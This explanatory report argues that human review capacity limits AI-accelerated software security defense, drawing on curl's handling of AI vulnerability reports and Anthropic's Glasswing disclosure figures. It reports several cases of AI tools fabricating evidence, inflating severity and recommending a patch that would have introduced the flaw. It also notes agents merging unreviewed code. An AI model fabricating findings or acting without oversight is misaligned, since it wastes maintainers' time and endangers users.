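# Human review capacity as the limit on AI-accelerated defense

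## How a finding becomes a fix, and where people decide

Human review capacity is the number of items that qualified people can judge properly in a given time. Its limits have become a practical worry in computer security because AI tools now find software flaws and draft repairs faster than the people responsible for the software can decide what to do about each one. Defense against disease may face a similar problem as AI tools propose more candidate medicines for drug regulators to review.

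People disagree about the remedy. Some want to protect reviewers' time, some would automate the checking and leave the decisions to people, and some would let tools act without waiting for approval. Others doubt that review is the main limit on defense.

Much of the evidence comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Maintainers, often unpaid volunteers, have the authority to accept those changes into a project. curl, a tool and code library for moving data over the internet, is a good example because its maintainers publish their procedure and their numbers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. So many AI-assisted reports have reached curl that its maintainers accepted none at all in July 2026, as Stenberg announced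 in *curl summer of bliss* on daniel.haxx.se.

Those reports describe claimed vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm, and maintainers spend much of their time separating vulnerabilities from bugs that only make the software malfunction.

### From report to verdict

In version 8.23.0, curl's maintainers fixed what Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in the project in a long time. (curl's vulnerability data suggest that this version came out on 14 October 2026.) The flaw concerned HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept a pointer to memory it had already released. While cleaning up, curl could download data from the server into that memory and then follow an address the server had planted there. This mistake, called a use-after-free, could let the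 server run its own code on the victim's machine.

Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner. Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, describes the scanner as a service that checks critical open-source code for security problems. Tong's report included a reproducer, a test case or program that triggers the fault but, unlike a proof of concept, doesn't necessarily show that an attacker can exploit it. AI has sped up this first step more than any other. Stenberg recalls that building a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, and says it now takes "just a prompt or two".

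At this stage, the reporter decides whether to file a report. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, asks reporters to check the finding, the proof and the proposed fix themselves first. One reason is that models often copy some of a project's code and write an exploit against the copy, which does not show that the real application is vulnerable.

Next comes triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, new and serious, and who should deal with it. At curl, a handful of trusted people receive private reports through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reporting, and one of them replies to confirm that a human has seen the report. When Stenberg (2025) described this routine in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, the security team had seven members and first responded within an hour on average. Assessing a report took from hours to several days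 and usually involved more than one member. A year of better AI tools has not obviously shortened this work. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) still estimated hours to days per issue and added that higher-quality reports take more time.

Triage also determines who may know about the flaw. Under curl's disclosure policy, the team keeps reports of HIGH or CRITICAL severity private until it can ship a fix. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked reporters to file LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public, where anyone may comment on the assessment, but a maintainer still makes the final decision.

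Validation is the harder step of deciding whether a real fault is also a vulnerability and how severe it is. curl's team chooses between the four severity levels and declines to use numerical scores. It weighs how difficult the attack is, what privileges and settings it requires, and what the attacker would gain. If a malicious server can only crash curl, the team will probably not count that as a vulnerability. It also will not count a small memory leak or, in most cases, a fault that appears only when a program uses the library in ways the documentation does not support.

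The team rated the HTTP/2 flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL because it is hard to exploit. The victim has to be uploading roughly 135 kilobytes to a malicious server. The attacker has to know the architecture curl is running on, match a sequence of memory allocations that differs from system to system, and fit the attack into about 23 bytes. Stenberg thought the most likely result of any attempt was a simple crash.

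Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes knowledge of how people use the software, which the faulty lines alone don't show, and AI tools are still weak at this. On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, one rated MEDIUM and the rest LOW. The maintainers confirmed five, all as LOW. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The confirmation rate, meaning the share of vulnerability reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities, was 11%. Part of the gap between claimed and confirmed vulnerabilities arose because curl had decided to raise its bar for LOW. Still, 41 of the 45 reports pointed to real bugs, and people had to sort all of them.

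### From verdict to installed fix

Writing the patch is often the easy part. Stenberg reckons that the fix is usually quick once the curl team has confirmed the issue. The team drafts a first version with the reporter during the assessment, partly to make sure everyone understands the problem. AI helps unevenly with patches. Some in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and then write the fix. The one completely wrong finding came with advice to replace correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

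Patch review is meant to catch such problems. curl's maintainers run AI review bots on proposed changes, and Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the bots can often find another issue or two after human reviewers have run out of objections. He still considers human reviews much better overall, because people catch other things and keep a change consistent with the project's design. A person still has to read every change and decide whether to merge it (accept it into the project).

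The team fixes a HIGH flaw on a private branch, a copy of the code that outsiders cannot see. At most seven days before the release, it warns the distributors of open-source operating systems so they can prepare. At most 48 hours before the release, it merges the fix in public, because its test systems work only on public code. It also writes an advisory listing the affected versions and assigns a CVE, the public identifier for a confirmed vulnerability. The HTTP/2 flaw became CVE-2026-92392. AI has added work at this stage, because as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use their models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code or problems the fixes missed.

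After curl releases a fix, other people decide when users get it. Many people get curl through a distributor such as Debian, which maintains a family of Linux-based systems. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* entry, which concerns a different curl flaw, lists the development versions of the system as fixed and two released versions, trixie and bookworm, as still vulnerable, with the note "Minor issue". Someone at Debian made that decision, and users of those versions have to wait no matter how quickly curl worked. Companies then choose when to upgrade their own machines. Software can also help them decide which upgrades are less urgent, by checking whether a program ever uses the vulnerable part of a library.

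### Tools that advise and tools that act

AI tools take part in most of these steps at curl but make the final decision in none. They are bounded tools, which return findings, checks or drafts and change nothing until a person acts on them. A system with delegated authority is allowed to take steps with outside effects, such as merging or deploying a patch, without case-by-case approval. The same model can work under either arrangement, depending on the permission it is given. Stenberg observes that some developers already let agents merge code that no person has looked at. If such an agent had processed the November batch, it would have merged the backwards patch into curl unless a test happened to stop it.

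A tool with a limited role can still take over a lot of labour. The software company Elastic built a triage system that puts each report through an eight-stage analysis, runs a separate review to challenge every conclusion and, where needed, reproduces the fault on a disposable virtual machine. A human then makes the final decision. Elastic says the system costs roughly $2 for a typical report and that its conclusions matched those of the company's security engineers 85% of the time in a test on 764 reports with known outcomes.

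That agreement rate implies about 115 disagreements in 764 reports, but it does not show how many of them were real vulnerabilities that the system dismissed as harmless. Human sign-off also does not guarantee careful review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and a tool that is right about six times in seven gives its users plenty of reason to check less carefully.

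### When reports arrive faster than people clear them

Suppose reports arrive at an average rate of *a* per day, and the team can clear *m* per day, which is its review capacity. While *a* is larger than *m*, the backlog grows by an average of *a* − *m* reports per day.

If *a* is smaller than *m*, the team keeps up on average, but reports still wait. They arrive in clumps, and an idle hour on a quiet day does nothing for the pile on a busy one. In the simplest queue there is one reviewer, reports arrive at random and the time each takes also varies at random. The mean time from a report's arrival to its completion is then

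1/(*m* − *a*).

Take a reviewer who can clear one report a day:

| Load (*a*/*m*) | Arrivals per day | Mean time to completion | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 days | Steady, about 1 report in hand |
| 90% | 0.9 | 10 days | Steady, about 9 in hand |
| 110% | 1.1 | Never settles | Grows by 1 every ten days, about 36 a year |

Raising a reviewer's load from 50% to 90% of capacity means 80% more reports but five times the mean delay. At 99%, the mean delay is a hundred days, even though the reviewer can still process reports faster than they arrive. Small increases in capacity reduce the delay just as sharply. With 0.9 reports arriving a day, raising capacity from 1 to 1.1 reports a day halves the mean delay to five days.

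In a real security team, unlike in this model, several people share the work, some reports take minutes and others days, and urgent ones are handled first. The table is therefore not a forecast for curl or any other team, but real teams should show the same general behaviour. In mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, about double the 2025 rate, and Stenberg warned on daniel.haxx.se that "the backlog just grows" unless the team handled reports roughly as fast as they arrived.

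The formula also helps sort AI tools by their effect on reviewers. A scanner that only produces more reports raises *a*. A filter that correctly rejects bad reports before a person sees them lowers *a*. A tool that reproduces the fault automatically should raise *m*, because it does part of the reviewer's job.

### Speeding up one step of a chain

A second piece of arithmetic comes from computer design. In the 1960s the engineer Gene Amdahl considered how much a whole computation gains when only part of it gets faster, and his result holds for any chain of steps that people or machines carry out one after another. Suppose one step takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster. The whole chain then becomes

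1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If discovery takes 5 days out of a 100-day chain and AI makes it 100 times faster, the result is 1/(0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05. The chain now takes 95.05 days. Even instantaneous discovery would leave it at 95.

curl has some real dates to try this on. On 6 May 2026 the team received a report that someone had generated with Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work the team had cut these to one, of LOW severity, and Stenberg announced the verdict on 11 May on daniel.haxx.se, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He planned to publish the flaw with version 8.21.0, which appeared on 24 June, going by curl's vulnerability data. That makes 49 days from report to release. If the scan took a day (a guess, for the sake of the sum), a scan 100 times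 faster would have cut a 50-day chain to 49.01 days.

An instant verdict would have shortened this delay by five days at most. The other 44 days ran from the verdict to the next planned release, because curl normally issues one every eight weeks and holds the announcement of less serious flaws until then. The team was short of hours in May and June, but more reviewers would not have got this fix announced much sooner unless curl had also released more often. A shortage of labour and a long wait for a release can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

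How much time faster discovery saves also depends on when we start counting. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that version 8.21.0 fixed another bug that had been in the code since 22 March 2001. If we count from that date, more than 99% of the time until the fix passed before anyone reported the bug. If handling the report took seven weeks, a hundredfold speed-up in discovery would have cut the total time by a factor of about 65.

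Under Amdahl's law, faster discovery can save a lot of time where flaws would otherwise go unnoticed for decades. But once tools can find a flaw in an afternoon, nearly all the remaining time is spent on the later steps, so speeding up discovery further does little to shorten the whole process. CNCF reports that many projects have got stuck at triage, and that Kubernetes, which has a more developed process, is also starting to get stuck at the next stage, developing and releasing fixes.

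### What it costs to read the results

In his October 2026 talk Stenberg quoted a striking price comparison. An AI scan with $315 in API fees, the charge for using the model, produced 3,560 findings that would cost $128,000 to triage. The original is Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company ran a basic scan with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 over a 1.8-million-line business application, which took seven hours. It then assumed half an hour of triage per finding, by an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, or about $72 an hour:

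3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160.

That is 1,780 hours, most of a working year, and about 400 times the fee for the scan.

This figure comes from Contrast, a vendor that sells security monitoring for running applications and recommends it at the end of the article. The half hour per finding was assumed rather than measured. Contrast also concedes that many of the findings are not worth triaging, so no sensible team would pay the full amount. On the same assumptions, triaging only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high-severity would cost $36,000. Spending five minutes on every finding would cost about $21,000.

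I would not rely on the $128,000 figure, but it is hard to dispute that the labour costs more than the scan. The engineer would have to deal with each finding in under four and a half seconds for the labour to cost no more than the scan.

Contrast estimated that a more careful scan of the same code, with a specialised agent for each type of flaw, would need far less triage but cost $43,000 to $107,000 in API fees, for a total of $65,000 to $150,000. It also tried using AI for the triage. A panel of three models voted on 523 findings, confirming 14.9% as real and marking 57% for further analysis, which left about 72% for people to review. Contrast's engineers found that half of these remaining findings were false positives. If a filter performed equally well on the original 3,560 findings, about 2,560 would remain, and triaging them at the same half hour each would cost about $92,000.

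## The maintainers' case that their time is the limit

Many open-source maintainers say they now have enough reports of flaws but too few people who know a project well enough to judge them. In his October 2026 talk, Stenberg called projects like his understaffed, underfunded and overworked. He expected backlogs to grow, because the number of maintainers is not rising as fast as the number of reports.

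curl is a good test of this claim. Many of its early AI-written reports were false, so it was natural to hope that better tools would solve the problem. During 2026 the reports became much more accurate, and the maintainers ended up with more work than before.

### Invented vulnerabilities

For more than six years, curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne. In 2025 Stenberg said the project had recently been receiving three or four reports a week and had received almost 600 since the start. By then many reporters were using language models to write their reports, and some no longer checked whether what they submitted was true.

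In his talk, Stenberg analyzed one of these reports, which described a crash and included a debugger session as proof. The function named as the cause does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session was made up, including its processor values. Someone who knows curl's code can spot a nonexistent function fairly quickly, but other false reports took longer to refute. In one week of December 2025, the team received nine reports and confirmed one. Some of the nine took substantial time to debunk, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, and the longest was 736 lines.

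The confirmation rate fell from around 15% in 2024 to below 5%. The team therefore went from reading about seven reports for every real vulnerability to reading more than twenty.

AI tools could already do better than this when skilled people ran them. In October 2025 the curl team finished working through 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in its code. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* reported that about 15% were real problems, which the team fixed. That comes to roughly 120 repairs, but someone also had to review nearly 700 items that led to no repair.

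A bounty encourages people to send reports without checking them. Suppose a report costs its sender *c* to produce and has probability *p* of earning reward *R*. Sending it is profitable whenever *pR* > *c*. Language models brought *c* close to zero, so even a report that is almost certainly false can be worth sending. The sender loses nothing when maintainers spend hours reading it.

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Stenberg's explanation, in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, was that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his use of AI, thought it was a great idea.

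The team also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code. Fewer reports came in, though some were still fabricated. Twelve days after the change, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, could not tell whether the drop would last or whether the new platform had caused it.

GitHub worked poorly for confidential reports. It emailed the full text of each one, which risked leaking it. The team also couldn't publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. Stenberg explained in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the team returned to HackerOne on 1 March and left the bounty closed.

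### Better reports and more work

After the return to HackerOne, the fabricated reports almost disappeared. By April the confirmation rate had recovered to 15–16%, slightly above its 2024 level, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was more than double the rate in earlier years. The wording and detail of the reports suggested that almost all of the reporters were using AI.

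It is unclear why the fabricated reports stopped. Closing the bounty had removed the incentive for people who hoped for easy money, but the models had also improved, and curl's figures can't separate the two effects. The figures do show that closing the bounty did not keep the number of reports down for long.

The higher confirmation rate can mean more work for the team. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some part of 2025, of which fewer than five were vulnerabilities. With twice as many reports, the same part of 2026 would bring 200, of which about 31 would be vulnerabilities. Another 86 or so would be ordinary bugs, since Stenberg puts the average share of "just a bug" reports at about 43% for most of 2026. About 117 reports would then need some kind of repair, more than the total number received in the earlier period.

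In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg lists the work of handling a vulnerability report: verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a detailed advisory, and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. A real vulnerability requires every step, while a false report can stop at the first, when a maintainer finds that the fault isn't there.

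Accurate reports are also harder to reject. A maintainer can dismiss a fabricated report after finding that a function it cites doesn't exist, but has to work out whether the behavior described in a technically correct report could hurt anyone. Models now find strange sequences of calls and combinations of options that make curl misbehave. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that nobody is likely to use these in the real world, but only someone who knows how people use curl can judge that with confidence.

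Reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, which adds to the maintainers' work. Stenberg would like a person to explain the problem briefly in the first paragraph, and finds it annoying when reporters leave even that to the AI. Several people may also run similar tools on the same code and report the same flaw, each with a long and convincing description. A maintainer has to understand these reports well enough to recognize the duplicates.

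Even experienced auditors mostly send curl issues that are not vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. The curl team confirmed one as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Halfway to the June release, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a record for the project. By 12 June it had eighteen. Stenberg expected curl to publish more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than ever. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

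Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stenberg, who sells support for curl and has asked for funding in the same posts. However, the project publishes reports, including invalid ones, once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can check his account of what reporters send, though not how many hours the team spends.

### A month without reports

The curl team's most drastic response was to stop reading security reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. It closed its HackerOne form for that period and, according to an advance warning on daniel.haxx.se, would not process security emails either.

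The maintainers felt relieved within days of starting the pause. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says they reviewed waiting proposals, returned to neglected parts of the code, improved the documentation and took some time off. He says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while.

curl broke a rule of the CVE system in July. In return for being allowed to assign its own CVEs, it has to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg told the people who run the system that curl would not meet this deadline in July, and that the organisation above curl could assign an emergency CVE if necessary, though nobody needed one.

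Paying customers could still get help during the pause, which gave worried companies a reason to sign a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though some may not have known about the pause.

The team feared a flood of reports when it started accepting them again. The first arrived within 30 minutes, but only seven came in that week, of which the team had confirmed one, as LOW. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* and the emails that followed, described the rate as still rather low on 14 August. Before the pause, curl had been receiving more than one report a day, so a month's worth should have been over thirty, but most of those never arrived.

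Nobody knows what was in those reports or whether they were worth sending. Some researchers may have forgotten about curl or moved on to other projects. The flood of reports had not really slowed at the other security teams Stenberg belongs to, which took no break. He also said he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he would be surprised if they had.

The pause was safe partly because nobody needed to report an emergency. The HTTP/2 flaw described earlier, which could let a malicious server run its own code, was reported to curl on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours. If someone had found a similar flaw on 1 July, nobody would have read the report for 33 days.

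### Ten reports a day

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The company Aisle then ran its own system on curl, and by the next day Stenberg had posted a new score of Mythos 0, Aisle 29. Six of Aisle's findings became CVEs, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

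This is the vendor's own account, and its title is promotional. But curl's maintainers describe a similar problem. A few days before the September release, they had to stop assessing reports so that they could prepare the new version without interruption. Afterwards they returned to a long queue, most of it from Aisle, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, wrote, which suggests that one company with a good scanner can fill the team's queue very quickly.

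Despite the overload, the maintainers confirmed the HTTP/2 flaw within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, and shipped the fix on 14 October along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Stenberg had published only two flaws rated HIGH since 2021, so one with that rating still gets everyone's attention. Less serious reports and the rest of the work on curl wait longer.

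The worst week came right after that release. From the weekend of 17 October, the team received about ten new reports a day, and Stenberg spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities by the end of that week. He does not say what caused the surge, but researchers could now use their models to examine the 22 new fixes in the October release.

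To see what ten a day means, imagine that all seven members of the security team (its size in 2025) worked 40 hours a week on reports and did nothing else. They would have 280 hours a week to share out:

| Period | Reports a week | Hours available per report |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, recent months | 3–4 | About 80 |
| Mid-2026 | More than 7 | Under 40 |
| Week from 17 October 2026 | About 70 | 4 |

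The real figures are lower, because the team also has to develop curl and not everyone works on it full time. A report takes hours to days and usually occupies more than one member, so the team could in theory have handled the load in the first two rows. At 70 reports a week, it would not have had enough hours even if everyone had done nothing but review reports.

### Why curl does not ignore them

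People who dislike AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the "slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) answers that the reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that a real flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it, so pretending otherwise would betray them.

curl has no legal duty to fix anything, since open-source projects normally offer no guarantees. It does have a reputation to protect. Some of the maintainers also sell support, and their contracts commit them to providing secure releases.

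Even if curl's maintainers refuse to recognise a real vulnerability, they may still have to deal with it. The CVE system has an appeals process through which someone else can assign the vulnerability a number.

The July pause is consistent with the maintainers' case because it was temporary. They ignored everything for a month but asked reporters to come back in August, and they have never proposed leaving known flaws unfixed. Permanently refusing reports would leave attackers free to look for the same flaws with the same tools.

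### The OSS Scanner delivery

curl had asked for the batch of reports that it received from Anthropic's OSS Scanner in November. One of its maintainers, Max Dymond, had enrolled the project at the end of October. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl", as daniel.haxx.se recounts. It also contained 23 findings that the scanner itself had classed as ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later.

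Stenberg turned the 45 reports into separate public issues, with a little scripting and a lot of manual work. He spread this over several days to reduce the burden on the team. By 18 November every report had an initial verdict of vulnerability (five), ordinary bug (36) or no real problem (four).

Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but that the scanner was "way too eager" to call its findings vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. The confirmation rate was below the 2026 average, partly because curl had raised its threshold for LOW-severity vulnerabilities.

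Labeling a bug as a security problem disrupts the maintainers' work because security reports take priority over everything else at curl. If the scanner had listed the 36 bugs as ordinary bugs, the maintainers could have fixed them whenever it suited them. Instead they "worked fiercely" to assess them. Stenberg also considered many of the problems theoretical, since no user had ever run into them.

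The delivery also roughly shows the team's review capacity. The maintainers judged 45 reports in at most thirteen days, or at least 3.5 a day, plus a few from other people. The rate may have been higher, since they could have finished before Stenberg wrote his post. But this was a sprint on mostly minor findings that came with reproducers. It also covered only judging the reports, and eleven of the reported bugs still needed fixing on 18 November.

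Stenberg doesn't regret joining, because the reports improve curl and he thinks someone else would probably have found and reported the same flaws anyway. But he says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### The same flood elsewhere

When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others were seeing more and better reports, people from 27 other projects said yes, including the Firefox browser, the Python language, the version-control system git and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and people receiving many reports were probably more likely to answer. In June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, added that wolfSSL, an encryption library, was struggling with the large volume of reports, like most other open-source projects.

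OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, went from about 9 security reports a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, has complained about duplicate reports on the kernel's security list. Maintainers spend time on duplicates without learning anything new.

The companies that search for flaws are also short of reviewers. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding vulnerabilities with its own models. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk and who now have to check the reports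 themselves.

### What maintainers have tried

Removing payments is the simplest remedy. A bounty made sense when finding a flaw took days of skilled work, because it persuaded people to spend those days on curl. Once a prompt can do much of the work, the money mostly attracts more reports. Google also suspended its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities, from 1 October. Closing a bounty could drive away skilled researchers who depend on the income, but curl has had no shortage of reporters, and the volume of reports doubled while it paid nothing.

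A project can also limit how much each person sends. In October curl's maintainers cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two. AI-assisted proposals had risen steeply, and Stenberg suspects that some of the people sending them did not understand the changes their agents had written. The rule applies whether or not a contributor uses AI, so someone with three good patches ready has to hold one back. It does not cover vulnerability reports, for which Stenberg would like the reporting platform to offer rate limits and minimum account ages. Such limits work badly when many people each send one report.

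Raising the bar for a CVE saves work after triage. curl's maintainers now class more of the far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, so they write fewer advisories and everyone downstream has fewer security notices to act on. They still have to read and understand each report to decide whether it meets the bar. They may also misjudge some reports, and a distributor that copies only security fixes into its older versions would have little reason to pick up a fix that curl had labelled an ordinary bug.

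As another remedy, curl began handling LOW and MEDIUM reports in public on 26 October. Outsiders can comment, propose fixes and help with advisories, and the maintainers will reconsider a verdict if someone gives them a convincing reason. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes that more people will share the work and that outsiders will spot incomplete fixes before a release instead of the day after. Publishing reports early should also reduce duplicates, because researchers can check whether someone has already reported a flaw.

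Attackers can read the reports too. curl publishes the official record of a flaw only when it releases the fix, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, says the details may already have been public for several weeks by then. With eight weeks between releases, a flaw reported just after a release could be public for nearly 56 days before most users can install a fixed version, whereas the fix for a HIGH flaw is public for at most 48 hours before it is released.

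Several weeks is a long time by current standards. Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance and a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers used to need months to turn a flaw into a widely available exploit and now need hours or days. He also says that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities and that nothing suggests this share is rising. Stenberg accepts that his policy will give attackers a slightly longer window at the expense of curl's users, which he calls unfortunate but unavoidable. He restricts the policy to minor flaws because "at least these problems are not terrible".

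The policy would be far more dangerous if researchers filed serious flaws in public by mistake. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. In the OSS Scanner delivery, the maintainers lowered the rating of most of the findings and raised none, which fits his view. A more mundane problem is that the titles of the first public reports did not make it obvious that they concerned security, so a maintainer could overlook this.

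It is too early to tell whether outsiders will take on much of the work. The policy was three weeks old when Stenberg published the results of the OSS Scanner delivery, and he was still asking readers to comment on assessments and review fixes. He credited curl's maintainers with the verdicts.

That leaves paying for more reviewers, the remedy Stenberg has asked for most directly. He wants companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can employ more developers. In June he thanked two new sponsors, Automattic and CodeRabbit, for $1,000 a month each. More than twelve sponsors of that size would be needed to pay one security engineer the $150,000 salary that Contrast Security assumed. The maintainers also sell older versions of curl with the latest security fixes added. The first three of these releases needed over a hundred patches in total, so some of the income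 pays for that additional work.

Stenberg doubts that much more money will come. He has said he is sometimes jealous of projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because the attention brought some of them enough funding to hire several full-time engineers. curl, which has avoided such disasters, has not received that kind of funding.

Organisations trying to help many projects at once include Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project; Akrites, a newer coalition; and Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. curl's dealings with Alpha-Omega show how such help can fail to relieve the shortage of maintainers' time. Alpha-Omega's representatives offered Stenberg access to Mythos, and he signed a contract, but the access did not arrive for weeks. In the end someone else ran the model and sent him the report whose five "confirmed" vulnerabilities shrank to one. The scan helped curl fix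 some bugs, but it gave the team more to read without adding anyone to help read it.

Even willing helpers can't judge reports straight away. In August, after Stenberg mentioned that nobody on the security team uses Windows, several people offered to help with the Windows version of curl. He told one of them that a useful contributor would first need to learn how the project works, how to build and test curl, how its code fits together and which network protocols are involved.

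## The sceptics' case that most findings are not urgent

Anthropic describes the same shortage as curl's maintainers do. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations use the model Mythos Preview to search their own software while Anthropic scans open-source code. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the bottleneck in fixing flaws as "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches for them".

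Sceptics question how much harm the programme's backlog does. If attackers would never have used most of these flaws, the delay does users little harm, and adding reviewers would do little for defense. Glasswing is a good place to test this because Anthropic publishes how many findings reach each stage, from a possible flaw flagged by a model to a patch.

### The first count, in May

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects. Coopersmith (2026) relayed this figure to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The maintainers had patched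 97 of the disclosed flaws, or 6%. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, concluded that the main bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical severity (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, so maintainers may have had longer to work on them. But the gap also suggests that overloaded maintainers chose the important reports first, in which case most of the remaining reports were not urgent.

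Anthropic gave three reasons for the low total. First, most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before it publishes a flaw. Second, some projects fix flaws without announcing them, so Anthropic has to look for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. Third, maintainers were overloaded. Several had told the company so, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. The first reason was much weaker by the autumn.

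### What the November ledger counts

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers use, has followed Glasswing since its launch. His latest analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), uses the 2 November update of Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the finding, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not altered them.

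By then Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Garrity's count divides them as follows, with the percentages recomputed:

| Status on 2 November | Findings | Share of ledger | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% | 12.8% |
| Awaiting disclosure | 193 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 22.5% | 4.4% |
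| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Total listed | 7,349 | 100% | 19.4% |

Some published versions of these numbers contain errors. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Anthropic had reported almost 13% of the 5,276 findings left after removing duplicates and withdrawals. Anthropic had reported 92% of those, which is almost 13% of all 37,966 findings. The magazine also wrote that less than 0.5% of the total had been fixed, but the correct figure is 0.57%. VulnCheck's table lists 1,670 duplicates while its text gives 1,654, and the counts add up only with 1,654.

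The most quoted comparison, 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, makes maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic had not told them about 87% of those findings. They had fixed 4.3% of the 5,083 that the ledger shows as reported.

Even that figure is a lower bound. On the same day, the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger listed 629 of 5,087 reported findings as patched, or 12.4%. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the ledger may be behind because the company keeps a finding's details private for a time after the patch. The 629 includes only the patches Anthropic knows about, so the true number could be higher.

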